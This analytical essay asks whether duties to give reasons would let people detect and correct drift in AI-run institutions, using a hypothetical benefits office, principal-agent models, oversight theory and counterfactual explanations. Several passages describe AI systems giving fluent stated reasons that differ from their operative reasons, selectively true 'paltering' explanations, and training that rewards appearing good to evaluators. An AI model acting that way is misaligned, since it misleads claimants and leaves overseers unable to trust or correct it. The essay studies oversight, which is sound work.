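# Institutional legibility: whether required reasons would let people steer institutions run by AI

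## What it means for an AI-run institution to drift, and to be legible

Institutional legibility is how well outsiders can tell what an institution decides, why, and who answers for it. American administrative law has pursued it since the 1880s, largely through reason-giving duties, which require institutions to explain their decisions. The subject has come up again because governments and firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions that people used to make. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and marked 445 of them as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article on how the public can oversee expert government.

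An entry in that inventory may be only a tool that an official uses. An AI-run institution, by contrast, is an organisation, or a function of one, in which AI systems make most of the decisions, while people set its purpose, oversee it or live under it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that agencies increasingly use AI to make and carry out policy, yet the standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still presuppose a human official. If an AI-run institution had to give reasons for its decisions, could people tell when it had drifted from its purpose, and correct it?

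### How a benefits office could drift

Suppose a national benefits office pays a weekly allowance to people whose health "substantially limits" their ability to work. An AI system reads each claim with its medical letters, decides it and writes to the claimant. A small staff handles complaints, and a minister answers for the office in parliament. The statute and the minister's instructions make up the office's mandate, the task that the law or an institution's owners have set it. The system grants 60% of claims in its first year and 42% five years later. Claimants are no healthier than before, and parliament has not changed the statute. An inspector who opens a file at random finds a courteous letter, accurate quotations from the doctor and a conclusion that a sensible official might have reached.

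A change of model could account for much of this, because the office rents its AI from a provider that releases new versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured how much a new version alone can change decisions in a different task, reviewing papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. With the same papers and prompts, the share of papers rated for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, on 183 randomly drawn submissions. It fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini, on 60 submissions. No paper moved up. The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate batch of 57, so the later version differed mostly in applying a stricter standard for acceptance.

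The harsher reviews were still mostly supported by the papers' text, which matters more for anyone who hopes to catch drift by reading reasons. Guo had another model check the listed weaknesses against the text of 30 papers, and it found support for 83% of the later version's points and 87% of the earlier version's. The later version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier one. An author who received one of the harsher reviews would find little in it to dispute, and no sign that the previous version would have let the paper through.

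These figures do not show a departure from a mandate. On a smaller sample, five successive Opus versions released between February and September 2026 put 82, 46, 54, 17 and 12% of papers on the accept side, compared with 31% of human reviews. The earliest version was much more lenient than the human reviewers, and the latest was much harsher. A change in decisions counts as drift here only if it is a gradual departure from the institution's mandate or from what the people it serves would accept.

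The office's decisions can drift even if it never switches to a new model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as venture investors and decide how much to invest. The pitch stayed fixed, and only the founder's university and name varied, with the name signalling gender and origin. Facchini ran the exercise three times over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available in the same way and under the same name a year later. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of what it had been. This change reduced a bias, but nothing guaranteed that it would. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit, and a model's answer does not show that the model has changed. The staff of the benefits office might not know when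 the model making their decisions had changed.

A proxy target would work more slowly. The minister cannot observe whether each decision is right, so the office counts something it can observe, such as the share of refusals that claimants overturn each quarter, and its engineers tune the system to lower that share. Better decisions would lower it, but so would refusing people who seldom contest anything because they have no adviser or have an illness that makes official letters hard to face.

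The system's reading of a rule can also tighten a little each year. At first "substantially limits" covers a man who cannot stand for an hour. The next year the system, which uses past decisions as a guide, treats a man who cannot stand for half an hour as the typical case, and the year after that the typical case also includes a hospital letter. Each reading is close to the one before, so only someone who compared the first year's decisions with the fifth year's would think they came from different laws.

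Political scientists often use "drift" more narrowly. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses it for cases where people deliberately hold a rule in place while its surroundings change. The US minimum wage does not rise with prices, so it loses value unless Congress acts, and those who want it lower need only block the update. The paper uses "conversion" for turning a rule to a purpose beyond its original one, as when corporations persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions. Either could happen to the benefits office. If its earnings ceiling stayed fixed through ten years of inflation, it would shut out claimants even if the AI made no errors and followed the letter of the mandate. That is why the wider definition includes what people would accept. But if parliament votes to make the allowance harder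 to get, the mandate itself has changed, and an office that follows it has not drifted.

Steering means both noticing drift and redirecting the institution, and different people may be able to do each. By the third year, the complaints staff may be fairly sure that something is wrong but have no authority over the model, while the minister who has that authority sees a quarterly figure that keeps improving.

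### Scott's legibility, and its reverse

The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the opposite view, from the state down to society. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), in the online magazine Cato Unbound, opens with a country road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it goes to Guilford. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and people in several other towns use the same name for their own roads to Durham. The names work well for residents but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, and on state maps the road is Route 77.

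Scott saw the same operation in land registers, censuses, standard weights and the permanent surnames that most Europeans lacked until at least the fourteenth century. In each case officials replaced a local practice that only insiders could follow with a uniform one that outsiders could read. This allowed them to tax and conscript people, and also to send them ambulances.

Institutional legibility is about the governed understanding the institution, rather than the institution understanding them. Caputo calls this "scrutability" and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's term. He divides it into two kinds. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a particular decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it.

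The benefits office shows why explaining decisions is of little use without identifying who is responsible for them, and vice versa. Its letters might explain every refusal clearly and still leave a claimant unable to find out whether the provider narrowed the rule with a new version of the model, the engineers with their target, or the minister with an instruction. Renting the model makes this worse. Facchini observes that accountability usually assumes that whoever explains a system also controls it, and that an organisation which buys its model from a provider does not decide when the model changes. Conversely, a minister could accept responsibility for everything the office does and be unable to explain any of it.

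AI safety research uses "legibility" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the word to a single AI agent, meaning its ability to present its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected outsiders can follow. An office made up entirely of agents that meet this standard could still be illegible as an institution. The five-year tightening of "substantially limits" would not appear in any agent's reasoning about any one claim, because no agent decided to tighten it.

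### What a legible picture leaves out

Scott meant his idea largely as a warning. To make something legible, officials pick out the few features they care about and ignore the rest, then tend to remake the thing to fit that simplified picture. His mildest example is the French tax on doors and windows. Assessors could judge the size of a house from outside by counting its openings, which was quick and, at first, accurate. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate, but the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

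The longer example, which Scott tells most fully in *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued 2020), concerns forests in Prussia and Saxony. In the late eighteenth century, foresters there sorted trees into five size classes, calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each class, and drew up tables that let an official estimate a whole forest's yield from his desk. The tables left out fodder, medicinal bark, birds and underbrush. The foresters then planted new forests to match the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. A crop could take eighty years to mature, and the first did so well that the method spread across the world. For most of the first century, the foresters' figures would have shown success. The harm became plain only with the second planting, about a century after the start, when the soil the old forest had built up was running out. An account Scott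 quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30%.

Something similar could happen to an institution that has to make itself readable. If the law required the benefits office to file one of twelve standard reasons with each refusal, auditors could count and compare the reasons. But the system might also start deciding claims on the grounds that match a standard reason, and neglect anything that doesn't.

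An AI-run office is also harder to read than the forests Scott describes, because it writes the account of itself that outsiders rely on. Scott remarks that a stranger who cannot read a place for himself depends on a local guide, who can manipulate him. Claimants and members of parliament depend on the office in the same way. Its stated reason, the one it gives for a decision, may differ from its operative reason, the one that produced the decision.

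*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) applies Scott's warning to the public oversight of AI. It examines official documents on public participation in three American cases: a family screening tool in Allegheny County, a Detroit policing project and Oakland's rules on surveillance. It concludes that agencies can manage participation exactly when they have translated it into categories that no longer threaten their authority. Its evidence is the wording of documents, which doesn't show what the agencies would otherwise have done. Participation partly escaped this process in Oakland, but the paper treats that case as a refinement of its thesis, so it is hard to see what would count against the thesis. It does seem right, more modestly, that an agency that writes the record of what the public told it also chooses the categories used in that record.

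Reasons can also be too long for a reader to follow. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency's explanation, which the statute says should be "concise", ran to 200 pages. He argues that duties of this kind made individual decisions easier to review but, as they accumulated, made government as a whole harder to understand. He also notes that the early courts could make an agency give reasons but could not ensure that the reasons were good.

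### Necessary or sufficient

The question matters because people could lose their influence over institutions gradually, without any takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets have served human interests partly because they depended on human work, and that as AI replaces that work, elections and oversight boards could survive in form but lose their effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that each handover might be reasonable on its own, yet together they could still weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. But ordinary updates and a badly chosen target would be enough to make the benefits office drift, even if that progress were interrupted. It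 is uncertain how many offices would drift in the same way, and whether anyone could reverse the drift.

Legibility could be a necessary condition for steering an institution, meaning that people cannot steer it without legibility, or a sufficient one, meaning that correction would follow once the institution gave readable reasons. Caputo makes the first kind of claim about accountability. He calls scrutability a precondition for it because people cannot meaningfully review, contest or sanction an action that they can neither understand nor attribute. He does not claim that scrutability is sufficient, and says outright that it is not itself accountability.

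A duty to give reasons could prove unnecessary or insufficient for correcting drift. A statistician with only monthly totals could spot the fall from 60 grants in 100 to 42, and parliament could order the office back to its earlier standard, without anybody having read a reason. Totals are a form of legibility, so this would be consistent with Caputo's claim, but it would show that an institution can be legible without stated reasons. Every refusal letter could also spell out the narrowed rule, and newspapers could print it, yet the office could carry on because nobody with the power to stop it did so. The cases that follow, from disability courts to shops run by AI agents, bear on both possibilities. They also bear on whether the duty makes correction more likely or faster even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient, a weaker claim that may be more useful to a legislator.

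## How a required reason is supposed to lead to a correction

The minister who answers for the benefits office has less information about its decisions than the system that makes them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims differ somewhat from hers, and she cannot easily check whether the agent does what she wanted. The minister faces both hidden knowledge, because the system has processed medical letters in a claim that she has not read, and hidden action, because she cannot see whether it took all the letters into account or only the last one.

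*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) describes the standard remedy as agreeing beforehand on a reward that depends on results and then paying for monitoring. The benefits office already has a reward of sorts in its target for overturned refusals, but that target is part of the problem. Correction therefore depends heavily on monitoring, and the main argument for requiring reasons is that they make monitoring cheaper.

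### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, an agent investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can investigate them too, and she can always overrule the agent. With probability E, she learns everything about the options and picks her favourite. Otherwise she learns nothing, and she approves the agent's proposal as long as their interests are not too far apart, because a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. The agent learns the facts with probability e. It has real authority when it knows the facts and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

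A system that reads every page of every claim has an e close to 1. If the minister's staff understand half of its decisions well enough to overrule a bad one, E is 0.5 and the system has real authority over the other half. If the caseload grows until E is 0.05, the system's real authority rises to 0.95, even though the minister has the same legal right to overrule it as before. Judges have been in this position too. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens said of a technical dispute about air pollution, as quoted by Caputo.

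The damage depends on how well the agent's interests match the principal's, which Aghion and Tirole measure with a number α between 0 and 1. If the principal's favourite option is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. With e = 1, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)αB, before subtracting the effort of her own enquiries. When α is 0.9, a fall in E from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces this payoff from 0.95B to about 0.91B, a loss that would hardly justify hiring another inspector. When α is 0.4, the same fall reduces it from 0.7B to 0.43B. Drift is a fall in α, so it does most harm to a principal who has already stopped looking. In the model, she also knows α, but a real minister may keep approving decisions because those made in the first year suited her.

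She also has less reason to investigate as the agent becomes better informed. In the model, she investigates until the cost of raising E a little further equals the gain, which is (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.8, that gain is 0.6B when the agent knows the facts half the time and 0.2B when it always knows them. So she would check a more capable system less, even if nobody cut the ministry's staff.

Reasons could push E back up by making each enquiry easier. An official with a letter that sets out the evidence and the rule might check a refusal in ten minutes instead of an afternoon. If the effort of investigating grows with the square of E, cutting the effort needed at any given E to a tenth makes E ten times higher, enough to take the minister from 0.05 back to 0.5. But in the same formula E also falls as B falls, so a minister who has little to gain from finding errors will leave reasons unread even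 when they are easy to check. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal is more likely to approve a proposal unread when the decision is urgent, and they mention outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is too late to do anything except accept it.

An agent has little incentive to offer this help unasked. In the model, an agent keeps some share of its own benefit when its superior chooses, and it gains from informing her only if that share is greater than e. The share cannot exceed 1, so an agent with e = 1 never gains. The argument applies even if an AI system doesn't want anything, because the "benefit" can be whatever score its engineers tune it to raise. It probably applies better to the company that supplies the system, since the company has a contract to protect.

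A principal who knows nothing can still use her formal authority to get information. In a case Aghion and Tirole give, one option would seriously harm her, so she approves nothing until the agent shows that its proposal is not that option. This is a small duty to give reasons. It works because the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it immediately and without effort. "Soft" information is only a suggestion. A bare statement that the evidence does not support the claim is soft, while a reference to a page of the doctor's report is harder. But an official who looks up the page cannot tell from it whether the office would have accepted the same evidence a year earlier.

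In the model, the principal either knows everything or knows that she knows nothing. This leaves out an important third case, in which she is wrong and sees no need to investigate. A fluent letter would put her in that position if its stated reason differed from the one that actually drove the decision. Such a reason would not raise E, and could lower it.

Close supervision also has a drawback in the model, because an agent that expects its superior to overrule it makes less effort to learn the facts. This objection seems weaker for software than for civil servants. A system does not skip medical letters just because the minister might overrule it, although a supplier might invest less in a product whose results officials keep reversing.

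### Police patrols and fire alarms

Members of parliament are further from the decisions than the minister is, and each has less to gain from studying them. Aghion and Tirole consider several principals who share the benefit of a good decision equally. Each is tempted to leave the investigating to the others, so the group ends up with less control than a single principal would have, unless the burden of investigating rises very steeply with effort.

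In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways legislators can oversee an agency despite this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their staff routinely examine what the agency does, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators set up rules that let people affected by the agency's decisions complain, and respond when they do. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still uses both terms in its oversight manual.

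Congress has tended to prefer alarms to patrols. *Congressional Oversight* (2016), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, traces this to electoral incentives, since patrols take time and win few votes, while alarms bring headlines. The preference can also be sensible. People who have lost an allowance know about it at once and have good reason to speak up, so legislators who wait for them avoid looking through files in which nothing is wrong.

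An alarm depends on the claimant receiving the reason while she can still contest the decision, and the reason must name the rule and the evidence clearly enough for her to see a mistake. Alarms serve citizens first, but they also show legislators where to look. A patrol depends on the office keeping reasons for all its decisions, including uncontested ones, in a form that an inspector can count and compare. Patrols serve officials, such as auditors and the ministry's own staff, whose reports then serve legislators.

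Alarms are good at revealing individual errors but often miss gradual changes in how the system decides. If the system mistakes a claimant for somebody else, she will notice. If it tightens its reading of "substantially limits" for everybody, she has only her own letter and cannot know that she would have won five years earlier. Claimants who are too ill or too badly advised to complain raise no alarm. A patrol could compare the first year's letters with the fifth year's, but legislators avoid patrols. Cheap, comparable reasons may therefore be more useful for patrols than for alarms, because they address the main objection to patrolling, which is its cost.

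An alarm also needs somebody to answer it. Nobody did in the case of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for debts it had no lawful basis to claim. McCubbins and colleagues point out that alarms restrain an agency only if it believes that its overseers can undo its decisions or punish it. Some evidence suggests that a response helps. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, examined more than 14,000 infractions by US agencies and found that those which received a congressional hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur. Committees choose what to hold hearings on, so some of the gap may reflect their choices. Even if hearings caused the whole gap, their effect would be modest, and many infractions would still recur.

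### Procedures as a means of political control

Scholars have long disagreed about how much this achieves. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to abdicating it. The other, more optimistic camp points to how much oversight legislators do. McCubbins and colleagues raise the difficulty for the optimists that legislators may be unable to reverse drift even when they can see all of it.

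A numerical example illustrates their argument. Suppose three parties can each block a new law, as the House, the Senate and the president can in the United States, ignoring veto overrides. The House wants the benefits office to grant 65% of claims, the Senate 55% and the president 40%. The office used to grant 85%, which all three thought too high, so they agreed on a law that lowered the rate to 60%. The rate then drifts to 42%. The House and the Senate want to return it to 60%, but the president vetoes the attempt because 42% is close to what he wants. If the rate had drifted to 30%, all three would want to raise it. The president would still prefer 30% to anything above 50%, so the rate would not return to 60%.

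The paper's model has two dimensions of policy and assumes the parties bargain only once. Parties that expect to bargain again might behave differently, and a parliament in which one majority controls everything would have less trouble correcting drift. But where several bodies can block a law, the party that benefits from drift can often block a correction.

McCubbins and two colleagues conclude that legislators do better to constrain an agency before it acts. Legislators can write the result they want into the law or, when they don't know enough to do that, prescribe procedures. The same three scholars had argued in 1987 that procedures keep an agency close to legislators' wishes without requiring legislators to monitor it. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of study notes on the 1987 article, quotes its explanation that constituents and courts then bear some of the enforcement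 costs.

American formal rulemaking shows how this works. An agency that is considering a rule change must announce it and invite comments. It must often publish a provisional version and invite more. It then holds a hearing where interested people can testify and cross-examine witnesses. Finally, it produces a record with the evidence for its choice and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. McCubbins and colleagues see the delay, which critics complain about, as useful because it gives legislators time to act while the old policy is still in force and the new one has not yet gathered supporters.

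Air pollution law provides an example. In 1970 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency fairly broad freedom to make rules. Court decisions then required the agency to keep already clean air from getting significantly worse. The paper argues that legislators had not anticipated this requirement and could no longer substantially undo it. In 1977 Congress changed the procedure to require a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the agency's intentions and the bases for its decisions.

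Unlike the reasons in a refusal letter, these explain a change the agency is planning, and it must publish them in advance where organised groups will read them. This serves the coalition of legislators that passed the law and the groups it meant to favour. Other citizens benefit if the procedure lets them take part. McCubbins and colleagues note that funding poorly organised groups can change who has influence, and so can the burden of proof. American law required drug companies to prove that a product was safe, but required regulators to prove that a chemical was dangerous. Requiring the office to justify each refusal may help sick people with no lobby more than inviting them to comment would.

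Procedures do not always help the groups they are meant to favour. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the comments an agency received when Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, changed how it paid doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. The paper allows that Congress may have controlled the agency by other means, but its finding is evidence against the idea that the comment procedure gave Congress that control.

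Procedures of this kind also need an event to trigger them, such as a new rule or a new model that the supplier announces. When the reading of "substantially limits" tightens slowly, there is no such event, and each year's decisions become the accepted practice before anyone has proposed a change.

### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the benefits office put all its refusal letters online, with the names removed, it would be more transparent but no more accountable on this definition, because publishing them would not require anyone in particular to read them or entitle anyone to demand an answer.

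The forum does not have to be the actor's principal. Parliament is the minister's principal, but a court that hears a claimant's case has delegated nothing to the office. The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot enforce their findings. They report to parliament, which presses the minister, who then presses the agency. If an AI-run office rents its model, the chain extends to the supplier, which may answer to the minister only through a contract.

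Different forums need different explanations. A court judges legality against detailed standards and mostly serves the citizen who brought the case. An audit office may look at cost or consistency, and a parliamentary committee at whether the policy works. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. One letter is unlikely to satisfy all these forums, because what a reader can correct depends on the type of reason she is given. Caputo adds that American courts have increasingly checked whether an agency's explanation is plausible rather than whether its decision is correct, so a system that writes plausible explanations can pass this review even when its decisions are wrong.

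The forum's own difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot work out who is responsible for what. Newcomers adopt existing practices, add a few of their own and leave before the results are visible, so conduct comes from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The yearly narrowing of "substantially limits" is one such fatherless tradition. Bovens thinks it morally fairest to judge each official on their own contribution, but if no official made one, the forum has no one to judge. It can instead hold the whole organisation or its head to account without finding a culprit, though this leads to a correction only if either can change the system.

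### The five steps

Taken together, these theories imply that a reason leads to a correction if five things happen:

1. The institution records the reason when it decides. Inspectors on patrol can sample only what is on file, and a judge reviewing a rule works from the agency's record.
2. The reason is true to the decision, so that the stated reason is the operative one. Otherwise it does not raise E, and the principal may believe she is informed when she isn't.
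3. Readers can compare it with the reasons for other decisions. Drift may be invisible in a single letter and obvious across five years of them.
4. It reaches someone entitled to act. A claimant with a right of appeal will do for a fire alarm, but a change to the system needs a forum with authority over whoever controls it.
5. A change follows and takes effect in later decisions. This requires that nobody with a veto prefers the drift, and that whoever orders the change can get it made.

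A correction requires all five steps. If each step held in 80% of cases, independently of the rest, all five would hold in only 33%. If the first four always held and the fifth held in 10% of cases, the whole sequence would succeed in 10%, however good the letters were. A minister who cannot change the model an office uses would therefore do better to spend money on gaining that power than on getting fuller explanations.

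The steps affect one another. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust their policies beforehand, so an office might correct itself before any forum has acted, but only if it expected the remaining steps to work. The cost of reversing a decision also affects whether it is corrected. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost, so she intervenes only when the loss is greater than that cost. If reopening old claims is expensive, a minister who compares each year only with the one before may never find a change large enough to act on, even though the total change over five years would justify it.

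### When watching makes decisions worse

All of this assumes that an agent will decide at least as well when people can see what it does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that it may decide worse. He distinguishes information about an agent's actions from information about their consequences. His example uses abstract states and signals, but it translates easily to a benefits office with human assessors.

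Half the claims are valid and half are unfounded. Half the assessors are able, but nobody knows which ones, not even the assessors. An able assessor always gets the right impression of an unfounded claim, but his impression of a valid claim is right only half the time. A weak assessor's impression of either kind of claim is right half the time. Each assessor cares only about how likely the minister thinks he is to be able.

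Suppose first that the minister sees each decision, later learns whether the claim was valid, and expects assessors to follow their impressions. If an assessor refuses an unfounded claim, her estimate that he is able rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If he grants it, her estimate falls to zero, because an able assessor always recognizes an unfounded claim. If the claim is valid, her estimate stays at 1/2 whatever he decides. Refusing can therefore help his reputation and cannot harm it, so he will refuse even claims that seem valid to him. This contradicts the minister's expectation, so there is no stable outcome in which assessors follow their impressions. In the stable outcomes that remain (Prat leaves mixed strategies out of the example), assessors make the same decision whatever the file contains. They are right half the time, and the minister learns nothing about who is able.

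If the minister sees only whether each decision turned out to be right, and not what the decision was, a success raises her estimate to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. The assessor's best strategy is then to be right as often as possible, so he follows his impression. He is right in 5/8 of cases, and the minister gradually learns who is good at the job. She does better than in the first case, even though she saw both the decisions and the results there.

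The effect depends on one answer making the assessor look cleverer than the other. If ability helped equally with valid and unfounded claims, assessors could follow the evidence while the minister watched without looking less able. Groups can behave similarly. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, which combines a theory of committees with an experiment, predicts that when outsiders can see the deliberations and the votes, less able members will vote for their first opinion even after the discussion has convinced them it was wrong, because changing position would reveal their lower ability.

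Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that watching results can also harm the principal when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a claim has a 60% chance of being unfounded, an assessor who wants to be right will refuse it. But if refusing a sick person does three times as much harm as paying a healthy one, the expected harm is 1.2 from refusing and 0.6 from paying, so the minister would want the assessor to pay.

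A benefits office could not adopt Prat's remedy because it has to tell claimants what it decided. The open question is whether to add reasons to decisions that people can already see. In Prat's model, a reason would be the assessor's report of his impression. If the report were accurate, the minister would judge the assessor's ability by his impression and the truth about the claim. She would learn nothing more from his decision, so he would have no motive to distort it. If he could write whatever he liked, he would refuse the claim and report an impression to match. Adding reasons therefore meets the objection only when they are true to the decision, which is the second step.

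Whether the model fits an AI agent depends largely on how people train and select the agent. An AI system has no career, but Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, argues that training a system to satisfy an evaluator can reward it for appearing to the evaluator to behave well. If the office's engineers tuned their system on inspectors' ratings of its letters, they would come close to Prat's assumption that the agent gains only from the principal's opinion. They could also tune it on whether decisions later proved correct, which would be closer to the long-term contract on results that his model rules out. Prat cites an earlier finding by the economist Bengt Holmström that more information never hurts the principal when she can contract on everything she observes. But a benefits office seldom learns whether a refusal was correct unless somebody appeals.

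Prat also assumes that the agent does not know its own ability. Some AI systems may have information about their own reliability, but he reports that his main results survive when the agent has such knowledge, although it conforms less. His assumptions may fit the system's supplier better than the system itself. A minister can renew the contract or switch to a competitor, so the supplier gains from her good opinion, much as an ambitious assessor would, and it can adjust the product to whatever she inspects. One precaution would be to keep inspectors' ratings of the letters out of the data engineers use to tune the system. The inspectors could still report drift, but someone would have to correct it another way, such as by giving a clearer instruction about what "substantially limits" covers.

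## Kinds of reasons, and what each lets a reader correct

An inspector can report drift only if the benefits office's letters contain something she can check, and a duty to "give reasons" doesn't specify what that should be. In the office's third year, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine, who cannot stand for more than twenty minutes, submits a claim with a letter from her family doctor. The office would have paid her in its first year, but its system now treats a hospital letter as part of the typical case and refuses her claim. The office could truthfully explain this refusal in at least six ways.

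| Kind of reason | What the office might write | Error it can expose | Who can use it | How to comply and tell the reader nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "The law pays this allowance only if your health substantially limits your ability to work. Yours does not." | A wrong rule | A claimant with an adviser | Quote the statute and stop |
| Factors and weights | "You scored 52 and needed 60. Standing counted for 40 points, sitting for 20 and medical evidence for 40." | A wrong fact, or a changed weight | The claimant, or an official with many letters | Name the factors but not which way they counted |
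| Counterfactual | "With a hospital letter, you would have received the allowance." | A wrong fact | The claimant | Pick a change she cannot make |
| General principle | "A family doctor's letter alone is never enough evidence." | Inconsistency, or a wrong rule | Officials, legislators and later claimants | Make it so vague that it fits every result |
| Aims and rejected options | "We want to avoid paying people who could work. We considered home visits and found them too expensive." | A changed aim | Legislators | Claim to have balanced everything |
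| Forecast | "Of every 100 people we refuse on this ground, at most 5 will be unable to work a year from now." | A false belief about effects | Officials and legislators | Leave out the number or the date |

Citing the rule helps her least. It would expose a gross mistake, such as the use of a repealed statute. But the office now reads "substantially limits" more strictly than it used to, and the citation wouldn't show her that, because it would be the same in a refusal from any year. *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, a law review article, imagines a judge who writes simply "Plaintiff wins because Marbury v. Madison", naming a famous case without explaining why it settles this one.

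Factors and weights let her challenge more of the decision. Suppose the office rates each part of a claim from 0 to 1 and gives her 0.8 for difficulty standing, 0.5 for difficulty sitting and 0.25 for medical evidence. With the weights in the letter, she scores 32 + 10 + 10 = 52. With the first-year weights of 60, 30 and 10, the same ratings would have given her 48 + 15 + 2.5 = 65.5, and she would have passed. She can dispute a rating using her own letter, but only someone who also has a first-year letter can see that the weights have changed. A language model that reads medical letters has no built-in scoring table like this, so the figures would explain the decision only if the office made the system score claims this way and decided by the score.

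American lenders have long had to explain refusals by naming factors. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the rules. A lender must tell a refused applicant the specific, actual reasons, in practice no more than four. But the official interpretation lets the lender write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". To find the main reasons, it suggests comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The lender chooses which comparison to use, and the two can pick out different factors.

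### What would have changed the result

Counterfactual explanations became prominent largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Such an explanation gives the input values that led to a decision and the result that different values would have produced, with everything else the same. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The paper proposes using these explanations to understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before applying again. If the office held thousands of records on the warehouse worker, she could use a counterfactual to find which of them to check for mistakes.

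A computer can find a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change in the inputs that produces the other result. "Smallest" needs a definition, because a year of employment and £1,000 of income have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the real case x and an altered case x′ as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much input k usually varies between people. A change therefore counts as large if people seldom differ that much, and the formula tends to favour answers that alter only a few inputs.

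The reason a person receives can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the network predicted below-average grades. The researchers used the same network with two measures of distance to find what would have raised the prediction to average. When they measured distance without adjusting for the inputs' different ranges, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted for the ranges, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

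The benefits office has a similar choice about what to tell the worker. It could truthfully and helpfully tell her that a hospital letter would raise her evidence rating to 1 and her score to 82. It could also truthfully say that she would have qualified if she could not stand at all, since a standing rating of 1 would bring her score to exactly 60. The second answer is useless to her and leaves out the hospital letter. Barocas and colleagues object that partial disclosure lets the decision-maker choose what to reveal, and that it may do so for its own ends. In an essay in the collection *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), John Allenbach and Richard Zeckhauser call misleading someone without lying "paltering". They expect it to flourish wherever the law punishes only lies.

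Even the helpful answer can leave the policy hidden. The worker may get her hospital letter and then her allowance, while the office goes on refusing people who cannot get a hospital appointment. In the law school example, the network was biased against Black students. The counterfactuals for Black students showed this by changing the student's race, but those for white students did not change race, so a white student would have seen no sign of the bias. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

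*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all existing methods for producing counterfactuals are local, meaning that they explain one input at a time, whereas a global explanation would cover the system's behaviour on all inputs. An inspector could partly reconstruct a global explanation by collecting local ones. If she found that a hospital letter would have reversed 3% of refusals in the first year and 40% in the third, she would have discovered a new requirement that no single explanation revealed. Barocas and colleagues warn that giving out many explanations eventually reveals the whole model. A private lender has reason to fear this, but for a public office it may be a good reason to give out the explanations.

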